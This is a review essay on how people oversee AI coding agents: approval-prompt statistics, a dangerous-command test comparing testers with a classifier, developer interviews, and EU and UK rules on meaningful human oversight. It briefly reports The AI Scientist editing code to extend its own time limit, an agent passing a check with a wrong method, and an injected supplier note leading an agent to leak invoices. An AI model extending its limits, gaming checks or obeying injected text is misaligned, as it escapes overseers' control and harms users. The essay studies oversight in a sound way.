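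The gap between the 39 per cent rejection rate for plans and the 3 per cent rate for commands does not measure how much less attention people pay to commands, because rejecting a plan is the ordinary way to revise it. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes changes before making any. The user can accept the plan or choose "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. Users may do this several times without ever thinking the plan was dangerous, whereas refusing a command is a more drastic step. The 39 per cent rate still suggests that people engage with a proposal when they can read it and have an opinion on it.

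Nor can the 97 per cent by itself distinguish a careful reviewer from an inattentive one. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests deserve refusal. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97 per cent. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97 per cent, but stops only about one of the bad ones. The same approval rate is compatible with almost any catch rate:

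| Bad requests per 1,000 | Bad requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 29 | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |
| 200 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 15% |

If *p* is the share of requests that deserve refusal, *c* the share of those that users refuse, and *f* the share of harmless requests that they refuse, the approval rate is 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*. The approval rate alone is not enough to work out all three values, but it does limit *c*. Users who refuse 3 per cent of all requests can catch at most 0.03/*p* of those that deserve refusal. If a tenth of all requests deserved refusal, they would catch at most 30 per cent of them.

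The true share is probably much lower than a tenth. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its own model classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. These are not the same actions that trigger prompts in Claude Code. But if the share were similar, at least 22 of every 30 refusals would have had a reason other than irreversibility, even if every irreversible action deserved refusal. The most likely reason is that the agent was making a harmless mistake. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-five per cent said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 34 per cent because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. People may refuse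 mostly to steer the agent, in which case the refusal rate is a poor measure of safety.

### Turning the prompts off

The settings that users choose are easier to interpret than their approval rate. According to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5 per cent had a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43 per cent had one allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule made the prompts close to useless. In the second, about half of them did, or about a quarter of all users.

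A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts, so users in those sessions had almost nothing to read. Sixty-two per cent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure is less informative because it includes both people who let a project's tests run without asking and people who turned off nearly all prompts.

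*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was too uninformative to support a decision (some reports involved both). The paper says users let agents act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Because all 290 cases ended in complaints, they cannot show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

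A more favourable explanation is that experienced users still oversee the agent, but in a different way. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic concluded that users move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

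This is plausible, but the interruptions do not look much like safety checks. People most often interrupted to give the agent technical context or corrections (32 per cent), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Preventing damage was not among the five most common reasons. An interruption may also come too late, since a command can delete a folder before anyone can stop it.

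### One dangerous prompt

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment that the study provided, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text in one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run the command.

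The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers refused 6 that it allowed, so they would have added only six catches to its 937. It follows from these figures that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have included many who clicked quickly from the start.

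Fatigue within the session also explains only a small part of the result, since around 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from other work, or they may have read the command without recognising the danger. Fewer prompts might help someone who has stopped reading, but not someone who cannot interpret a shell command. The published results include only the testers' answers, which are consistent with either explanation.

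Chance is not a serious concern with this many testers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 16 per cent. A bigger problem is that none of the testers' own files were at risk, so they may reasonably have approved commands that they would question on a work computer. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is also unclear how well they knew the command line. The article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". Willison accepts that constant requests for confirmation lead to unsafe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let through 11 per cent of the commands.

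The classifier's 89 per cent catch rate means little without its rate of false alarms, which Anthropic does not give for this experiment, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent, so it seems unlikely that the 89 per cent came from blocking indiscriminately. That earlier version also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who did check every action carefully.

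Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, designed the comparison and published it in a product announcement that also advertises higher output from auto mode users, so it had a commercial reason to want manual approval to look bad. The result is also unflattering to Anthropic, however, because manual approval was the protection it had given most of its users by default. Even if the true catch rate were three times the reported 13.6 per cent, most dangerous commands would still get through.

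### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, where people did have something to lose. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something fully reversible, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

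Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Manual sessions did worse at every severity level the company tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ widely even if the two modes were equally safe. For example, each mode could have had 100,000 sessions, with serious unintended harm in 24 of them. If the safety systems flagged 381 of the manual sessions and 1,000 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. Anthropic does not say how many sessions were flagged in each mode, so readers can neither rule this out nor calculate a margin of error.

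Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's website, describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who leaves auto mode when a session touches production systems and verifies each action by hand. Anthropic recommends manual review in such cases. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities to damage a production database than auto mode sessions, whichever form of review works better.

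Broad allow-rules work in manual mode, whereas auto mode sets them aside, so some of the harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without a prompt. If so, the comparison still describes manual mode as people use it, but it does not show that anyone looked at a dangerous command and approved it. The tester experiment is better evidence of whether people approve dangerous commands, because the testers and the classifier all faced the same test.

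### What outside researchers have found

Programmers' accounts of their own habits partly match Anthropic's figures. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

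But 76.6 per cent also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That is hard to reconcile with how few of Anthropic's testers stopped a clearly dangerous command. The testers may have been less experienced or less concerned than the programmers surveyed. The survey answers are also work-as-disclosed, and people may sincerely intend to check deletions more carefully but not always do so, since someone who is skimming may not notice that a command deletes something.

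Wu and colleagues asked more directly about lapses. They listed seven types of action, such as reading secret files, running destructive commands and accessing the internet, and 64 per cent of the developers said they often approve at least one type without close review. The figure was 61 per cent among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67 per cent among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful programmers evidently treat reviewing code and approving actions as different jobs. This may be because code stays in the project, where they can read it later and other people may see it, while a command may leave no trace in the code.

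Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because they are based on self-reports from volunteers and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as unreliable or ineligible. If anything, people probably understate how often they approve things without looking.

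Two experiments produced much higher catch rates than Anthropic's. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each from an imaginary agent, and half of the requests violated the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but a hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file. With a conventional approval prompt, participants still refused 45 per cent of the bad requests.

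In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6 per cent of those 7 actions. Their decisions varied widely with the action. Of 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Many users would welcome the phone call, so approving it is hardly a sign of inattention.

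| Experiment | Participants | Bad requests | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers on coding tasks | 1 per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The higher figures are compatible with the lower one because the conditions differed. In both outside experiments, judging requests was the participants' only task and bad requests were common. Yan also described every action in plain language. Anthropic's testers had programming to do and, after a long run of harmless prompts, had no reason to expect a dangerous one. Real use of a coding agent is closer to the testers' situation. The participants and requests differed too much across the studies to show how much each factor mattered, but the outside results make it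 unlikely that people are incapable of judging an agent's requests.

The content of the prompt also seems to matter. When Hossain and colleagues showed one group the exact details of the action, participants approved 43.3 per cent of bad requests, compared with 55 per cent with the conventional prompt. A group that also saw the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps approved 32.5 per cent. A fourth design arranged the same facts around the consequence of the action, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoices, and participants approved 24.2 per cent. Each group had 20 people, so the last improvement could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth design and 16 with the conventional prompt, which is a lot to ask of somebody who faces a hundred prompts a day. Participants also refused slightly more of the harmless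 requests.

Fatigue may not be the only reason people approve actions they should refuse. In Yan's study, one group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and as a result saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18. Yet they approved 67 per cent of the prompts for actions that went too far, against 40 per cent in the group that decided on every action by hand. Writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this explanation. The study is a limited test of fatigue, because the session took about 11 minutes and nobody had time to become as tired of prompts as a programmer who has been answering them for months.

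## How do professionals supervise an AI agent through a whole task?

A programmer who hands a whole task to an agent decides what it may touch, agrees on an approach, approves commands and checks the finished code. In July and August 2025, the Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers about this work for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Of these, 13 had programmed for at least seven years and 12 used agents every day.

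Twelve of the 17 also worked at Microsoft, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The researchers chose heavy users at well-resourced firms because they expected other people to have the same difficulties, but worse. They did not watch anyone work, so their findings describe work-as-disclosed.

### Before, during and after the task

Some oversight happens before the agent has a task. One developer keeps a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revises a file that explains the project to it. Others leave the default settings alone. One has little say in the settings because a different team set up the agent.

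Developers then ask the agent for a plan, question the plan, and break the work into pieces small enough to test separately. If the agent keeps misunderstanding, one developer writes the crucial lines of code himself and leaves the rest to the agent. Another learned not to let an agent work alone on a large project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and a different one hours later.

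While the agent works, a developer can follow its log and stop it if something goes wrong. The interviewees rarely did this, and most never sought out the agent's reasoning. They relied instead on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. One found that an agent seldom recovered after a correction, so he preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

The interviewees talked most about reviewing the work afterwards. One reads and approves every line of code that has to fit into a larger system, since colleagues rely on him to know how it works. Another lets the agent work freely on a prototype that only has to work in a demonstration. Reviewing is slow because the developer did not write the code. One developer spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Developers also feel they have to review everything again after each correction,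 in case the agent has altered something else.

Developers of agents often assume closer supervision than this. When OpenAI announced an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because they could interrupt, take over the browser or stop a task at any point. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, object that a pause button does not help people who cannot tell when to press it. People who are not watching the agent cannot tell either.

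The interviewees may have had a good reason not to watch their agents work. In production software they mostly gave agents small tasks, which one developer said took between a few dozen seconds and a minute, so they could wait for the result. Runs of 15 to 25 minutes were mainly for prototypes or came from the most advanced users. Agents have since become able to work alone for much longer, and a user who ignores an agent for an hour takes a bigger risk than one who ignores it for a minute. We cannot tell from the interviews whether developers now watch long runs more closely. Doing so would be tedious, and research on vigilance gives little reason to expect them to do it well.

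### What usage logs add

Logs of real sessions offer a partial check on what the interviewees said. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in Anthropic's data. Sessions averaged about 13 user prompts, so there was a little over one interruption for every two sessions. In another 45.7 per cent of turns, users pushed back after the agent had stopped, for example by correcting it or reporting that something did not work. This fits the interviewees' account of responding mostly to finished work.

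But a low interruption rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate. A developer who follows every step and sees nothing wrong leaves the same log as one who isn't watching. The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's data on its own employees, whose interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They may have paid less attention, or the agent may have needed less correction.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) provides better evidence on watching. In its user study, participants had a panel that displayed the agent's steps, but they did not follow it continuously. Some cared mainly about the result and trusted the agent with the steps in between, while others checked the panel often to keep a sense of control.

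Some agents normally work without live supervision. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of sessions with agents that run on the servers of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A developer assigns the agent a problem or writes a short request, and the agent works alone until it opens or updates a pull request, which is a proposed change for others to review. Oversight then depends on the original instructions and the review.

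The logs match the interviewees' accounts less well on planning. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang and colleagues analysed 11,579 sessions from two other coding tools and found that developers rarely specified a task at the start and refined their requests as they went along. The interviewees, by contrast, described drafting plans or full specifications before the agent wrote any code. They were a select group, and many worked on production software at a large company, where a bad design is hard to undo. They may also have described occasions when they planned more carefully than usual.

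Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each transcript and attributed every meaningful decision to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. That matches the interviewees' division of labour, though the measure doesn't distinguish planning decisions users made before the agent started from those they made during the session.

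Each user message led the agent to take about ten actions, and sometimes over 100. Anthropic excluded sessions that ran without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity, so people probably direct less of the work overall than these figures suggest.

### Four shortcuts in review

If developers seldom watch the agent, much depends on the review at the end. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers use in this review. Two of the researchers at first disagreed about whether the shortcuts were risky habits or ways of coping. After rereading the interviews, they agreed that the shortcuts are imperfect but necessary for a review that is good enough. The team did not measure how many errors developers miss when they use each shortcut.

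Several developers treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did. They read the plan and look at the result, but ignore everything in between. This saves a lot of reading and works if the plan is detailed and the agent keeps to it, but fails if the agent does something else without saying so. Sakana AI found an example while testing The AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When experiments ran over their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who had read only a plan to run the experiments within the limit would not have known. Claude Code users do engage with plans, rejecting 39 per cent of them, but reading a plan carefully cannot reveal whether the agent later departs from it.

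Developers also take passed tests as proof that the code is correct. Test results are much quicker to read than code, and a failed test shows which part needs attention. One developer thought he could stop reading the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted, but few sets of tests are that complete. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the silent defects that most participants missed had all passed the automatic checks.

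The shortcut is even weaker if the agent writes the tests. Suppose a shop wants to discount orders of £100 or more, but the agent takes this to mean orders over £100. It may write code that refuses the discount at exactly £100 and a test that checks for the refusal. The test will pass even though the customer pays too much.

A third shortcut is to skim. Developers glance over lists of functions, summaries of changes or the agent's explanations, and look for anything odd. This can be a good way to find something missing or out of place, but it is much less likely to reveal a plus sign that should be a minus. One developer looks through the names of new functions before releasing code and asks the agent whether it needs the ones that seem unnecessary. For large changes, another has the agent draw a diagram of how data moves through the program. The diagram helps him see whether the main parts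 are connected, but the agent may repeat its mistake in the drawing.

Finally, developers trust the agent when they are working with something unfamiliar. One released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and said they "looked legit". Relying on such a review may be reasonable for a common task where a mistake would show up quickly and be easy to undo. But the review will miss any error that only an experienced Go programmer would recognise, however long the reviewer spends on the code.

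One developer gives two agents the same prompt and trusts the answer more if they agree. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent gets 20 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 4 per cent, so about 6 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they make all the same mistakes, perhaps because ambiguous prompts mislead them both, they always agree and 20 per cent of those answers are wrong.

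The logs give a rough idea of how much light review might weaken security. In 41 per cent of Baumann and colleagues' sessions, the agent wrote over 99 per cent of the code that the user saved to the project, a practice known as vibe coding. An automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security vulnerabilities per line in vibe-coded work as in code people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as in code they wrote with the agent.

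Poor review is only one possible reason for the vulnerabilities, because people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project, and the logs do not record who read what. Users also kept 65 per cent of the agent's lines when vibe coding, compared with 56 per cent in joint sessions. The researchers point out that this could mean either better code or less scrutiny. Given the vulnerabilities, better code is probably not the whole explanation.

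### Right answers from wrong methods

Checking the result can fail even when the reviewer knows the correct answer. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code carry out ordinary research tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines the outputs and logs afterwards, rather than watching continuously.

In one task, the agent had data on the movement of a group of fruit flies while a small light went on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. The agent's results fell within the permitted margin, so the team at first believed it had succeeded. When they examined its procedure, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

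That fly happened to be close to the average. If five flies move at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second, the average is 10, and an agent that uses only the third fly gets the right answer. If it used only the fifth, its answer would be 40 per cent too high. Someone using the agent for new research would have no known answer to compare with, so they would be even less likely to notice the mistake.

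Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. The lead researcher checked this quickly by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they do not, something has gone wrong at an earlier step. He could skim the work effectively because he knew what a walking fly should look like on a graph.

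But he also described an error that can go unnoticed in the graph. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four conditions. Overseers need to know what the system can do and how it tends to fail. They need to observe its steps as well as its output. They need to control what it may do, for example by limiting its access to data. And they must be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, but builders of the agents Passi and Singh have seen put most effort into intervention and sometimes control. Adding a confirmation button is easier than giving the user a usable account of what the agent has done.

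Simply recording everything does not solve this. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to find the answer, and anyone checking their work would have had to read 7,230 words.

Control also has a drawback. The laboratory team debated how much of the scientific method to put in the instructions. Too little detail might lead the agent to choose a bad method, but too much would mean the scientists had done the difficult part themselves. The developers in the interview study also had trouble deciding how much to explain.

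These conditions overlap with the four in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Knowledge and observation together make up what that paper calls epistemic access, while control and intervention correspond roughly to causal power. Passi and Singh's list leaves out the overseer's attention and motives, although they ask employers to provide time and authority for the job. Both were favourable in the laboratory, where the team's purpose was to find out how agents fail. A developer with a deadline has less reason to recheck a result that looks right.

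### Does using agents erode the skills that oversight needs?

Overseers may also lose knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs to understand the task, notice anything unusual and question plausible answers. Bainbridge had already pointed out that people who monitor a machine get little practice at the job it does. Mitchell and colleagues add that newcomers may never acquire the skills at all. Overseers then approve more of what the agent does, and if developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve rather than correct.

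The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is of uneven quality. The most relevant comes from two medical studies. An observational study at several centres found signs that doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2026) studied cancer specialists using AI for a year and concluded that early gains had hidden a gradual erosion of expertise. Both studies concern experienced professionals over long periods, as the argument requires, but neither is about people supervising coding agents. An observational study also cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time.

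Mitchell and colleagues also cite, as initial evidence, a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. People who do less of the writing might well show less of the brain activity that goes with it, but that does not mean they have become worse at judging an essay. Some of the other evidence comes from personal accounts, including an anonymous Reddit post and a doctor's newsletter about giving up AI note-taking. Such accounts can suggest what to study, but they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

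Some of the evidence concerns problems other than loss of skill. The developer who struggled to change a font size still knew how to program, but she did not know that particular code because the agent had written it. Older experiments on automation found that people who only monitor a process lose track of what it is doing, which can happen within an hour and may pass once they are involved again. A loss of skill over months would be more serious, because neither rest nor a better explanation of the code would restore it. For people who supervise agents, it is also the problem with the weakest evidence. A developer who spends all day reviewing an agent's code may also get better at reviewing, even while getting worse at writing code.

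Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions and relies on the user to authorise them partway through a longer plan. This is a good reason to think supervising agents is harder, but it does not show that people become worse at it. The agreement among these works is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Passi is an author of the interview study, the laboratory report, the cancer study and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues.

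Anthropic's session data support the premise that expertise matters. A model rated how well each user understood the task. Sessions with apparent novices ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so an expert whose skills declined slightly might lose little. Understanding the task mattered more than knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent.

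These figures compare different users and do not follow anyone over time, so they cannot show whether skills fade. They are also a poor measure of oversight, because Anthropic's model counted passed tests, saved code and the user's approval as evidence of success, and a session could have all three even if the user missed a silent defect.

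## Does a promise that a human will decide mean that a human decides?

Developers who supervise a coding agent are mostly protecting their own work. But people who apply for a loan, a job or a benefit may never see the AI system that assesses them, or the person who is supposed to check it. Lawmakers have therefore made that person's role a legal requirement. The rules that matter most are Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns how companies design risky AI systems for oversight, and Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

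### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those that organisations use for recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control. Most coding agents fall outside this category. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (the company that supplies the system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The provider must also enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

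- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such a system's output (automation bias);
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available for this;
- (d) decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

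These clauses describe abilities rather than results. Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it does not require them to pass a test. A provider can satisfy much of (d) and (e) by building the right controls, but (a) and (c) also depend on who the overseers are. Clause (b) is harder to interpret, because people can know about automation bias and still be affected by it.

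Some of what is missing is the responsibility of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. An analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), explains that Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Even if a provider adds an on-screen warning about over-reliance, the deployer still decides how quickly reviewers must work through their cases.

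The strictest clause concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. At least two competent people must "separately" verify a match before the deployer acts on it. "Separately" could mean that neither knows the other's answer, or only that both look at the match and sign. Nurses at the Sydney hospital did independent checks for 1 per cent of the doses for which the policy explicitly required them. If the two-person rule is disproportionate under EU or national law, it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, the fields in which a false match may do the most harm.

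None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

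Official guidance is also incomplete. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to issue guidelines that cover Article 14, but the draft guidelines of May 2026 are about which systems count as high-risk. AESIA, Spain's AI agency, has a guide to Article 14 based on the 2024 text. Technical standards may matter more, because the law presumes that a system complies if it meets the relevant European standard. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard, on quality management, has been published, and the rest are still in development.

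In a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act contains few specifications on technical design and leaves providers to determine suitable measures. She asks, among other things, when oversight counts as sufficiently effective. Until a standard or a court settles that question, a provider who wants to comply has little guidance beyond the five clauses.

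### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Data-protection law contains a test of whether a human decides. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation cannot avoid this by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes. Guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, which the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, require oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated.

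In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which concerned a German credit-scoring agency, the EU's highest court held that calculating a person's score can itself count as an automated decision. This applies when a lender bases its decision decisively on the score, even though the lender has the last word. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies therefore depends partly on what the lender's staff do with the score in practice.

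Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, explains what meaningful involvement should include in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect it, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. This applies to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The reviewer must also step in before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved.

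The guidance includes an example that meets the test. A clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a manager reviews the data and then issues a warning. But the description would be the same whether the manager spent ten minutes finding out why the employee was late or two seconds clicking "confirm". The ICO's (2026) impact assessment for the guidance refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

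AEPD is more explicit about time. It gives the hypothetical example of an employee who has to oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. That is 10,000 pages in a 480-minute working day, or about 21 pages a minute. Nobody could read and analyse reports that fast, so supervision is impossible in practice, however competent and independent the employee is.

Organisations have an incentive to describe a decision as human, because Article 22 then no longer restricts it. That incentive is now weaker in the UK. An article on recruitment from Chambers, a legal directory, explains that employers can either accept that their process is automated and apply the required safeguards, or redesign it so that a person is meaningfully involved. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, human involvement has no effect on whether a system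 is high-risk. A company therefore cannot avoid the oversight requirements in Article 14 by promising that a human will be involved.

A reviewer can influence decisions without improving them. If a system gets 90 per cent of yes-or-no decisions right and a reviewer reverses 10 per cent of them at random, accuracy falls to 82 per cent. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates the EU's own institutions, therefore defines meaningful oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. For safety purposes, this is better than a definition that requires only influence, though the document is not presented as an interpretation of the law. The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that meaningful intervention has not yet been fully defined.

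### Green's objection and the replies to it

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Some of the policies restrict decisions made by algorithms alone, some stress that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm, and some require human input to be "meaningful".

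Green argues that such policies let a government use a risky algorithm if a person oversees it, even though the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and often cannot tell which is which, so their oversight provides much less protection than it seems to. Green also argues that the requirement makes matters worse by legitimising the algorithm. Officials and the public accept a tool they might otherwise have rejected, and when it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

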